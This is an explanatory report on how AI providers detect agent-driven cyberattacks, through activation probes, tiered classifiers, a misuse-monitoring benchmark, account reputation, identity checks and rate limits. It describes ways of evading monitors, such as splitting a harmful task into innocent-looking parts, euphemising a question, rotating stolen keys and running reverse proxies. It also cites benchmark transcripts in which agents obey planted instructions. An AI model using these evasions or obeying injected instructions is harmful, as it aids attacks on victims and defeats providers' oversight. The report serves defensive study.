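The catalogue has entries for scanning a network and for stealing a password, but none for an agent that reads the scan results, decides which password to steal and chooses where to use it. A list of the techniques used would therefore look the same whether a team of people carried out the attack over several months or agents ran most of it in a few days.

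### What gave other attackers away

Anthropic's September 2026 report concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. In one case, GTG-10007, two of the operators of an espionage campaign against roughly fifty organisations were undergraduates at a Chinese university. They had agents search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. An agent would load a product's software into a decompiler, which turns machine code back into readable code, and work through it in thousands of calls, mostly decompile requests made one after another. It then wrote exploits for the flaws it suspected and tested them on copies of the product in a lab. One such workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

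This pattern is distinctive, and a provider could probably detect it easily, but a legitimate vulnerability researcher would produce much the same one. The clearer evidence came from a separate workflow, where the group tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment at government organisations. The group also had thirteen agents collecting material from military and government websites on a schedule, but plenty of honest companies collect public web pages that way.

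Another standard method is to compare an account's activity with its own past, which should work well when a thief takes over a customer's key. GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist, made this harder by collecting exposed API keys and rotating between them, so that the malicious requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of its 42 targets, which included European political parties and media outlets. Rotation can keep the volume on each key modest, but someone who connects the accounts can still see that requests on different keys concern the same targets.

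Many of the clues in OpenAI's reports were unrelated to pace or volume. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI (2025) also described malware developers who posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals.

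Other operators gave themselves away in what they asked the model to write. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence campaign whose operators used ChatGPT to edit work reports that revealed their security precautions. Google found a similar clue when the Chinese-linked group APT27 used Gemini to help develop software for managing a fleet of devices. The code fixed each connection at three relays, whereas an ordinary private network usually has one. Google took this as a sign that the group was building a network to hide the origin of its attacks.

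OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a case closer to a behavioural signal. A fake dating agency in Cambodia combined hand-typed prompts with an automated chatbot, which OpenAI considered unusual for a scam network. But honest developers also test chatbots by hand before and after automating them, so this combination would be weak evidence without the content of the messages.

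Published cases are biased evidence of what works. Providers have good reason not to disclose signals that attackers could learn to avoid, but they lose little by mentioning a tip from another company. Behavioural signals may therefore matter more for detection than published cases suggest.

In the newest case, most of the evidence was outside the providers' view. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google found a system that compares widely used programs before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and launches it with no human involved. Investigators identified the operators as Russian speakers from comments in the code, and learned about the French targets from data on the attackers' server. The attack tools left noisy traces, but the system used both commercial models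 and models on the attackers' own machines, so any one provider would have seen only part of the work.

### Order, targets and autonomy

An attacker can slow an agent down or spread its requests over more accounts, but changing the order of an attack is harder because each step depends on an earlier one. An agent has to find a system before it can exploit it, and it needs a working password before it can log in elsewhere. A provider can therefore look for sequences of steps, such as an agent finding a password in one tool's output, trying it on several other machines and then copying data in bulk. A security tester may perform the first steps too, but has much less reason to sort a client's private data by intelligence value.

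Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is developing signals for such patterns, including multistep autonomous execution and an AI's own decisions to move from one system to the next. To detect these patterns, a provider has to know what each action did, which a count of requests doesn't show, and it needs a reasonably complete record. If an attacker spreads the steps across several accounts or several companies' models, each provider may see only a few harmless-looking steps.

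An agent's targets often reveal more than its actions. A company's own agents mostly work on the company's systems, whereas GTG-1002's went after about 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies with no obvious connection. Internet addresses and company names in the tool calls can reveal this spread. But a security firm with many clients will show the same spread, and the provider can't tell from the session whether those clients gave permission. GTG-1002 exploited this by claiming to be such a firm.

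This signal also appears late, if at all. In the study of 832 accounts, two-thirds used the model to develop malware, and someone still writing malware may not have named a victim yet.

Autonomy is the hardest of these signals to interpret. Attackers build software around a model so that it can carry out many stages of an attack with little human input, and Anthropic expects this software to remain a better marker of danger than the techniques they use. But Anthropic also warns in its September report that autonomy and harm are separate matters, and that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Honest customers also want agents that work unattended. Autonomy is probably most useful for deciding which suspicious session to investigate first, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval can reach many more victims before anyone reviews its case.

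## Monitors that read what the agent does

A monitor has to read an agent's steps to recognise a suspicious series of them, and reading everything closely is expensive. Having a second model of similar size check every interaction could roughly double a provider's computing bill. Platforms had the same problem with human reviewers, who could never read everything people posted, so they arranged their checks in tiers. A cheap filter checks everything, a more expensive classifier checks what the filter flags, and people review the cases still in doubt.

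### Google's tiers for harmful advertisements

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google detected advertisements that sold counterfeit goods, stole personal information or installed malware. Google had millions of advertisers, whose ads led to billions of web pages, and the vast majority of the ads were honest.

For the kinds of abuse that were hardest to detect, the first tier was a single coarse model with high recall. It cleared the many ads that were obviously fine, and some false positives were acceptable. The remaining ads went to specialised classifiers, one for each kind of abuse. These needed high precision because Google used their scores to block ads automatically. The engineers also tried adding more stages, but settled on two because each extra stage needed a lot of tuning by hand.

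If the models gave no confident answer about an ad, Google could send it to a human expert. Google had tested cheaper, crowdsourced reviewers, but their labels weren't good enough, so it used specially trained staff. More senior experts regularly re-checked a sample of their decisions. The experts also wrote detection rules by hand. These rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact, but they let Google respond to a new kind of attack within minutes of discovering it.

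In a tiered system, a false alarm from the first filter uses only a little more computing, and it matters less that experts are slow because they see few cases. AI providers also use tiers but have less time, because an agent may take dozens of actions in the several minutes an expert can spend on one ad. The early tiers therefore have to run while the agent is still working.

### Probes and classifiers

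The cheapest tier is often a probe. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

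Anthropic's first design used two classifiers rather than probes, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimated that together they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Testers later found ways to hide evidence of misuse from both. In one attack, they scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. In another, they had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so its answer looked harmless to a classifier that read nothing else.

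Cunningham and colleagues responded by having one classifier read the answer together with the question. This was more robust but used 50% more compute than the old pair, so they put a probe in front of it. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier, and the system then combines the two scores at nearly equal weight. This takes about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything, although part of that saving came from a more efficient classifier rather than from screening with the probe. If the old pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

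The cheaper system does not seem less robust. Testers found one serious vulnerability in it over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 attempts against the classifier alone. These counts are too small to show which is more robust. The cheaper system refused slightly more production traffic, 0.05% compared with 0.038%.

Those classifiers look for help with weapons of mass destruction. Cyberattacks are harder to screen for because requests for help with them resemble both defensive security work and everyday coding. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect cyberattack requests. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check each prompt.

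The simplest probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. It averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short request for an attack barely changes the average if the prompt also contains hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. To fix this, the researchers averaged over ten tokens at a time and used the highest result. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to do the same job.

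| Input | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Innocent security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
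| Attacks rewritten as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Since the probe and the language model have different weaknesses, Kramár and colleagues combined them. Their system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to the language model. When it sent on about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower overall error than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. Even a version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than Flash. Google has since deployed probes based on this work on Gemini.

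Google's tests covered users' prompts, not agents' actions. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for agents at Reflection AI. The probe keeps a small memory that it updates with every token, so an earlier message can affect the score of a later action. They trained it on about 52,000 conversations. A language model had split these into more than a million chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless.

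The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult innocent sessions. The probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in new sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model working from a prompt, caught 72.7%. With the limit at 1%, the probe caught 65.0% and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%.

At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. The probe's main advantage at that setting was locating the harmful part of a session. A provider needs to know this to stop one action and let the rest of the work continue.

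False alarms were much rarer on ordinary work. Across 3,217 innocent coding sessions with real users, the probe flagged 0.56% at the looser setting and 0.09% at the stricter one. At the stricter setting, it caught 92% of the harmful sessions that the researchers had generated for training and testing, but only 73% of those from actual deployment. A provider that tested a monitor only on synthetic attacks would probably overestimate how much real misuse it catches.

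The probe slowed the model only slightly. With 64 people using the model at once, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared the model's four processors and by 0.6% when it ran on a separate fifth processor.

A probe works only with the model it was trained on and needs access to that model's activations, so a company that builds agents on someone else's model usually has to use monitors that read the text.

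### Judging the action or the conversation

A language model can read that text as a later tier of review, before a case reaches an employee. Its performance depends heavily on what the provider asks it to rate. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this at the University of Oxford in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using about 6,200 transcripts and 17 monitor configurations.

About half of the transcripts involve split tasks, also called decomposition attacks, in which a user divides a harmful job into innocent-looking parts, as GTG-1002 did. There are 582 harmful jobs of three to thirteen requests each, and 583 innocent ones for comparison. A harder version of each harmful job mixes in unrelated innocent requests. Another 1,644 transcripts follow a harmful job until the agent refuses to continue.

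In the other 2,828 transcripts, the agent comes across planted instructions in material such as an email. It obeys them in 1,881 transcripts. In the remaining 947, it ignores them and finishes the user's task.

These transcripts are partly simulated. The harmful requests and planted instructions come from earlier benchmarks, but a single model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's responses and made up the results of its tool calls. For planted instructions, Gemma continued recorded agent runs from the point where the agent had just read the instruction. A monitor could therefore score well by detecting patterns in Gemma's output. Pramod and colleagues tested for some of these clues, for instance by hiding the harmful goal from Gemma while it wrote, and found that this hardly changed the results, but they couldn't rule out other clues.

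The benchmark ranks monitors by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

One monitor read the whole conversation so far and rated how malicious the agent's latest action was. Its AUC was 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on planted instructions. A second monitor read the same text but rated the overall intent of the tasks in it. Its AUC was 0.96 on split tasks but only 0.52 on planted instructions, which is hardly better than guessing.

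The second result arises because every transcript in the planted-instruction set contains a malicious instruction, including those in which the agent ignored it. A monitor that rates the content of the conversation reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it. This monitor gave the highest possible score to 63% of the innocent transcripts, so no threshold could have brought its false alarm rate below 63%.

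Ready-made safety classifiers had a milder form of the same problem. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to recognise categories of harmful content, scored 0.91 on split tasks and 0.80 on planted instructions. None of its categories covers an agent that follows instructions from someone other than its user.

Having the monitor reason at length before answering improved results less reliably than changing the question did. On split tasks, it raised Gemma's AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 but slightly lowered the AUC of another model, Qwen3.6, which wrote 38 to 113 times as much text when it reasoned. Long sessions also add to the text a monitor has to process. If it rereads the whole conversation at every step, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

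### The harm window

A monitor gets full credit under AUC even if it first flags a transcript after the agent has sent the stolen data, so Pramod and colleagues also measured when the first flag came. For each harmful transcript, they define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the final goal.

In one example, a user gets an agent to steal passwords from a company's employees through a series of small requests. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects passwords from the replies, logs in to the company's systems and, at message 68, emails the stolen data to the attacker. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag before the window is early, one inside it is timely, and one after it is late, so recall has three parts:

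recall = early + timely + late

For planted instructions, the monitor that rated the agent's latest action flagged 95% of harmful transcripts inside the window, which was usually only two messages long. Every monitor did far worse on split tasks. The best monitor's first flag came in time in only 50% of cases, even with the thresholds that gave the best timing and with up to 10% of innocent transcripts flagged.

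That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same transcripts they tested on. A provider has to choose its threshold beforehand. The next table shows the results for harmful split tasks when the researchers also chose the threshold beforehand, with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| Monitor | Early | Timely | Late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then rates them | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
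| Rates the agent's action from the latest message alone | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Rates the agent's action from the whole conversation | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Rates the overall intent of the conversation | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |

Almost all the badly timed flags were early. In the password example, the agent writes the phishing email before it commits to sending it, and by then the user's requests have started to form a pattern. A monitor that reads the whole conversation may find this suspicious enough to flag before the agent does anything the benchmark counts as harmful. Raising the threshold would delay some of these flags but also let more attacks through.

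Whether these flags are mistakes is debatable. Of 21 that were examined, 18 were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's passwords, two were for steps that were already harmful, and only one had no harmful content behind it. The monitor that rated overall intent also lost credit over a small difference in timing, because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it.

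Most providers would probably want to know about the phishing email at message 14. But a company that trains its staff to spot phishing might ask for the same email, so at that point it makes more sense to watch the session closely than to close the account.

Monitors also flagged many transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm. Monitors that rated the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48% of these transcripts on most models, because of something earlier in the conversation. The monitor that rated overall intent flagged more than 80% on most models. It typically gave the refusal itself 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because a message declining to help with fraud is good evidence that the user wanted fraud. A provider might reasonably investigate such a user, but it has no harmful action left to block.

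A bigger problem for a provider is that the benchmark allows 10% false alarms. At that rate, a monitor would flag a million out of 10 million innocent sessions. With a 2% limit, the three main Gemma monitors had a usable threshold in only one of six tests, counting each kind of attack separately. So the benchmark is more useful for comparing ways of building a monitor than for estimating how one would perform on real traffic.

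Alfano and colleagues also measured when their probe flagged harmful sessions, and it was late more often than early. At the looser setting, its first flag came before the first harmful chunk in 10% of harmful sessions, within that chunk in 56%, and after it in 28%. It never flagged the remaining 6%. The late flags may not count as late in the Oxford sense, because an agent may need many more steps after the first harmful one to finish the attack.

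### The same actions in defence and attack

Even a monitor that understood every step would make some mistakes, because security testers and attackers use many of the same techniques. A transcript can show that an agent used one of these dual-use techniques without showing whether it was allowed to.

Google's results show this effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of innocent security questions but only 0.3% of ordinary coding requests. Kramár and colleagues chose to tolerate this difference. Their overall error score counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as much as one on an innocent security question. As a result, most customers get few false alarms, but people who defend computer systems get many more.

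The text of a session may reveal little about whether the user is an attacker. In one test session from Alfano and colleagues, a user describes the routine retirement of a billing system, then tells the agent to overwrite its financial records with random data so that nobody can recover them. The probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3 did not. The researchers count the session as a disguised attack, though an employee who really was retiring an old server could send much the same messages.

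Suppose, in an invented example, that the transcripts of 1,000 sessions are alike in every relevant way, but 950 sessions come from authorised testers and 50 from attackers who claim to be authorised. A monitor that has only the transcripts can't tell the two groups apart. If it flags every session, 95% of its flags are wrong, and if it flags none, it misses all 50 attacks. A more capable monitor would have the same problem, because the information it needs isn't in the transcripts.

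Published recall figures may understate this problem. When Alfano and colleagues had a language model label their data, a chunk counted as harmful or harmless only if every plausible answer to a series of policy questions led to the same verdict. They excluded the other chunks from the accuracy figures. Those chunks probably include many dual-use cases, so the 93.1% measures how well the probe handles clearer cases.

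A longer transcript sometimes helps, for instance if a supposed tester starts selling the client's data. Otherwise the provider has to find out who the customer is and whether the target's owner agreed to the test. Google's advertising system faced a similar problem, since a page that sells counterfeit goods presents them as genuine. Its classifiers used information about the advertiser's account as well as the content of the page.

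## Account reputation and identity checks

Account reputation is the trust a service places in an account based on its age, history, payments and verified identity. It can help a provider tell an authorised security tester from an attacker when both type the same words, because the two are unlikely to have the same history with the provider.

### How a reputation score works

A reputation score estimates how likely an account is to be abusive before it does anything suspicious. The service starts with the rate of abuse across all accounts and adjusts it for each thing it knows about this one. Age counts in an account's favour because few abusive accounts last long. A year of undisputed payments suggests that the card isn't stolen. A phone number or passport costs money to obtain and connects the account to a person. Past violations count heavily against an account.

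*Mobile phone Verification* (2014), from the DMA, a British marketing trade body, describes how an online service can send a new user's phone number to a company called Telesign, receive a risk rating and block the sign-up if the rating is bad.

The score changes how the provider should read a monitor's flag. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 100 new accounts is malicious, but only one in 100,000 accounts with two years of undisputed payments is. The monitor from the earlier example, whose flags multiply the odds of abuse by 44, flags one account from each group. The chance of abuse is then about 31% for the new account and 0.04% for the old one. The provider might reasonably pause the first and only watch the second.

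Services therefore give new accounts lower limits and less benefit of the doubt. The Google engineer Hearn (2012) wrote in a mailing-list post, *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor*, that Google treated young accounts more aggressively than established ones. Sellers of fake accounts know this, and some charge more for old ones.

### What a fake account costs

Reputation stops a profit-seeking attacker only if a trusted account costs more than the abuse earns. An attacker makes money when:

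e × d > c

Here e is what the account earns per day, d is the number of days before the service closes it, and c is what it cost to get. A service can lower e by restricting new accounts, shorten d by catching abuse sooner, or raise c by making sign-up harder.

The best evidence on the market for fake accounts comes from researchers who bought them. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission, at a median price of four cents each. They also recorded advertised prices for other services. For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought Google accounts that sellers had confirmed with a phone number.

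| Account | Price each |
|---|---|
| Hotmail (advertised) | 0.4–3 cents |
| Twitter (bought) | 1–20 cents |
| Facebook, no phone check (advertised) | 10 cents |
| Facebook, phone-verified (advertised) | 45 cents–$1.50 |
| Google, phone-verified (second study) | 8.5–50 cents |

Each check at sign-up raised the price of an account. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 without one. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92% of the sellers' attempts failed, but their software kept trying. Phone checks made the largest difference, because a seller needed a SIM card or some other way to receive a text message.

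Account age added little protection. Sellers left accounts unused for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one seller's accounts were almost a year old. Twitter had suspended only 8% of the unused accounts by the time of the analysis, because its defences mostly targeted spam and these accounts hadn't sent any.

Thomas and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise the sellers' registration software from details such as naming patterns and the time it took to fill in the form. Twitter suspended the several million accounts the classifier identified. Right afterwards, the researchers ordered another 14,067 accounts from the sellers, and 90% were already suspended. Of the accounts they ordered two weeks later, 54% were already suspended.

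Prices did not rise appreciably after this crackdown, but buyers got fewer working accounts for their money. At the median price of four cents per account, a buyer who got no replacements would have paid about 40 cents per working account just after the suspensions and about nine cents two weeks later. The effect was already fading because the suspensions destroyed the sellers' stock without making it any harder to register new accounts.

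Google's crackdown on phone numbers pushed the price of phone-verified Google accounts back up after a fall. Sellers had found a free texting service that gave out a new number for each CAPTCHA they solved. They used each number to claim five more from Google Voice, Google's phone service, and registered five accounts on each of those, so one CAPTCHA yielded 25 accounts. As cheap numbers like these spread, the price of accounts fell by 30 to 40%. Google then blocked the numbers that people could get for a CAPTCHA and let other known internet phone numbers verify only one account each, after which prices returned to their earlier level.

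Both crackdowns worked, but only Google's took away something cheap that sellers needed for every new account. Microsoft tried a third approach in December 2023, when it took legal action to seize the websites of a group that sold fake Microsoft accounts. Sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60%, roughly the share of sign-ups that Microsoft had been identifying as abusive.

### Usage tiers at AI providers

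AI providers sort API customers into usage tiers, which set how much each customer may spend and how fast it may send requests. Anthropic's standard tiers allow $500, $1,000 or $200,000 of use a month. New organisations may start in an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, which Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes as part of how the company prevents fraud and abuse. Anthropic raises limits automatically based on usage history and account standing. *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* says customers can request an increase, but no deposit or purchase moves them to a higher tier.

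OpenAI instead sets usage limits by how much credit a customer has bought. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists three paid tiers, which customers reach after buying a total of $5, $100 or $500 in credit. The highest allows up to $200,000 of use a month. An older, stricter table, which a user copied into the forum thread *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, required $1,000 in payments and a wait of at least 30 days for a top limit of $10,000 a month.

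Neither system would be much of an obstacle to a patient attacker. Attackers can spend the credit on the model, so one who planned to spend $500 anyway gets the higher tier at no extra cost. A 30-day wait is inconvenient, but Twitter account sellers routinely waited that long. Tiers are more useful against people who open an account with a stolen card and try to spend as much as possible before the cardholder notices.

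Some models and features also require proof of identity. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that a business may have to give its legal name, address and registration or tax number, which OpenAI can check against official records. An individual needs a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned user to return. Anthropic is introducing similar checks for a few uses.

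### Verified access for security work

Both companies also run programmes that relax their cybersecurity safeguards for customers who pass further checks. In April 2026 Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release widely. OpenAI offered its security tools to more people and verified who they were, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic has since widened access too, and individuals can now apply for its lowest tier, which includes newer Mythos models.

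The next table summarises the programmes as of late 2026. It is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the help pages for Daybreak, the current name of OpenAI's trusted access scheme.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming security flaws | Identity or business records, description of the work |
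| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | The above, plus evidence of testing work |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models | Identity or business review |
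| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the strongest models, and access to specialised security models | Organisation review, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

The checks for Anthropic's Red Team tier are mostly about professional standing. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. A criminal could fake some of this, but that would take much more work than receiving a verification text.

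Verification helps when attackers' transcripts look like those of legitimate users. In the earlier invented example, 950 sessions came from authorised testers and 50 from attackers, so a monitor that flagged them all was right 5% of the time. Suppose 900 of the testers' sessions and one of the attackers' come from verified accounts. If the provider flags only the other 99 sessions, 49 of the flags, or about half, will be right. It would miss one attack, and that attacker would also face weaker safeguards than before.

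But approving a customer is different from approving each job. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and it takes their word. An employee of an approved firm could still direct an agent to test a company that never agreed to it. Partly for this reason, monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data unless they have an exemption, and it prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier.

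### Stolen keys and shared accounts

Someone who steals an API key also gets its owner's reputation. In July 2024 Microsoft found that thieves were using its customers' keys to make illicit content with Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. They had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people that December. Two months later it named four of them, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the network divided its work. Some members wrote tools to get around the safeguards, and others adapted the tools and sold access, often at several price levels. The buyers made sexual images, many showing celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft seized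 a website the group depended on under a court order, and members then began blaming one another.

The operation included a reverse proxy, a server that takes requests from many people and forwards them with a key that belongs to someone else. According to a tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers, one such proxy had more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft did not confirm. Their requests would have looked to Azure like requests from the customers whose keys they were using. Microsoft's complaint alleges that one defendant also had a proxy for Google's cloud service and what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

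A strong reputation makes an account more attractive to steal, so verified access needs stronger protection against theft. Anthropic's programme requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. This would at least have interrupted the extortionists who used one stolen key for about three weeks. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. These rules cover only approved security users, so a thief can still use an ordinary customer's leaked key for anything the ordinary safeguards don't stop.

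A reseller can open an account, pay its bills and sell access to anyone without stealing anything. To the provider, this may look like a growing business, so the account's reputation can improve as the reseller takes on more customers, including criminals. Resellers also helped hide some of the distillation networks that became known in 2026.

An honest company that builds a product on the model presents a similar problem, because its users benefit from a reputation they haven't earned. OpenAI applies its rate limits to organisations and projects, not individual users, and advises customers to set limits for their own users, which a careless customer may not do.

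The security programmes deal with this by not extending trust to people they haven't checked. OpenAI does not allow members to offer Daybreak to their own customers. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude in client work if they get a separate approval and their own staff run the model and review what they deliver. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, where a stranger could most easily benefit from the firm's reputation.

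### When one session is enough

Reputation works well against abuse such as spam, which has to continue for a while to be profitable. An extortionist may need only one successful break-in, and an agent can do much of the work in a few hours. If a verified account cost $1,000 and the break-in earned $50,000 (both invented figures), the attacker would make a large profit even if the provider closed the account the same day.

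Checking for past violations doesn't help against an attacker who has none, and not every attacker is trying to make a profit. A government's hackers can afford to buy an account with a good history or build one carefully. Someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake may not care about losing money. An agent can also go wrong by itself, even if its owner is honest and has a good record.

A provider can use reputation to decide how much benefit of the doubt to give in ambiguous cases, but it should be reluctant to let a good history cancel strong evidence of misuse in a session. In the odds calculation, the odds of misuse might start at one in 100,000 for a trustworthy account. If its agent is visibly encrypting a hospital's files and writing a ransom note, that evidence is so strong that the starting odds hardly matter.

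### The dispute over identity checks

Identity checks are most justified when a model has a dangerous capability that relatively few people need. A penetration tester who wants help writing exploits has a professional reason to prove who they are. In return, they get fewer wrongful refusals, which matters because innocent security work triggers so many false alarms.

Identity checks also make it easier to hold people responsible. Microsoft needed an investigation and a court case to identify four members of the Azure network, whereas a verified account is already linked to a name. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks help the company prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. But this is Anthropic's argument for its own policy, and it includes no figures for how much abuse the checks prevent.

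ID checks raise a privacy concern because they can connect a person's legal name to everything they ask the model. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect and hold the ID and selfie. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or use the data for training, but it can view the records when needed, such as during an appeal, and will disclose data when the law requires it. Members of its security programme usually have to accept data retention too, which puts both their names and their conversations on record. A testing firm may find that acceptable, but a researcher who studies a government's surveillance software could reasonably worry about it.

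Identity checks also shut out some honest people. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it rejects digital IDs, scans and expired documents. Its support staff can't override a failed check. In the forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer says that software misread a document because of its language and that they couldn't retry verification, so they couldn't use the advanced models they needed. In another thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, someone asks whether OpenAI accepts Russian IDs, and the reply is essentially to try it and see. These threads show that such problems happen, but not how often.

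Cruder checks can exclude people because of what others on the same network do. When Google cracked down on cheap phone numbers, it also limited some Indian and Indonesian mobile carriers to one account per number. Yet even on the carriers abusers used most in those countries, 91% to 99% of registrations were good. A family sharing one phone would have been limited to one account because of abuse by strangers. The DMA article called this kind of risk "weblining", after redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

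The remaining objection is that determined attackers will get through anyway. The security company Trend Micro describes services that sell the text-message codes needed to register accounts, so buyers don't have to handle phone numbers. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found a shop advertising verified accounts on 11 platforms, including Gmail and PayPal, for $2.10 to $40 each. Some of these offers may be scams, and a check that requires a passport and a live selfie is harder to fake than a phone check. But an attacker could pay a real person to take the selfie. In the Google study, many phone numbers came from the same countries as the low-paid workers who solve CAPTCHAs, and those labour markets might supply passports and selfies too.

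An identity check can be worth having even if some attackers get past it, but it has to burden attackers more than honest users. That seems likely for access to exploit-writing tools, where a few thousand professionals might each spend an hour on an application. If hundreds of millions of people had to pass a check for ordinary use of a chat app, the total burden would be far larger and the benefit per person much smaller. Providers could measure the cost to attackers as Thomas and colleagues did, by buying verified accounts on the underground market and tracking the price.

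## Velocity limits

Attackers buy extra accounts partly because services limit what each one can do. A velocity limit is a cap on how often an account may do something in a given time, such as send a friend request or call an API. On a social network, these caps barely affect honest users, because a person can only click so fast. Agents aren't limited to human speed, so an AI provider has to set the cap on some other basis.

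### The token-bucket rule

Many services enforce their caps with a token bucket. The tokens here are permits to make requests, not pieces of text. Each account's bucket gains r tokens a minute, up to a maximum of B. Each request uses one token, and an account with an empty bucket has to wait.

An account starts any period with at most B tokens and gains at most rt more over t minutes, so:

requests in time t ≤ B + rt

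*Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) sets the same bound for internet traffic. With B = 100 requests and r = 10 requests per minute, an account can make at most 700 requests in an hour and 14,500 in a day. Anthropic uses this rule for its API. A simpler rule that resets a counter every hour would let a customer use one full allowance at 1:59 and another at 2:00.

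Someone with N accounts has N buckets, so the bound becomes N(B + rt). Stein and colleagues reported that attackers on Facebook were already using fake accounts this way in 2011. Ignoring the burst allowance, an attacker who wants to send R requests a minute needs R/r accounts. If each account costs c, the attacker pays cR/r, so the cap is barely an obstacle when accounts cost a few cents. Halving r doubles the attacker's cost, but it also halves the request rate allowed to every honest customer.

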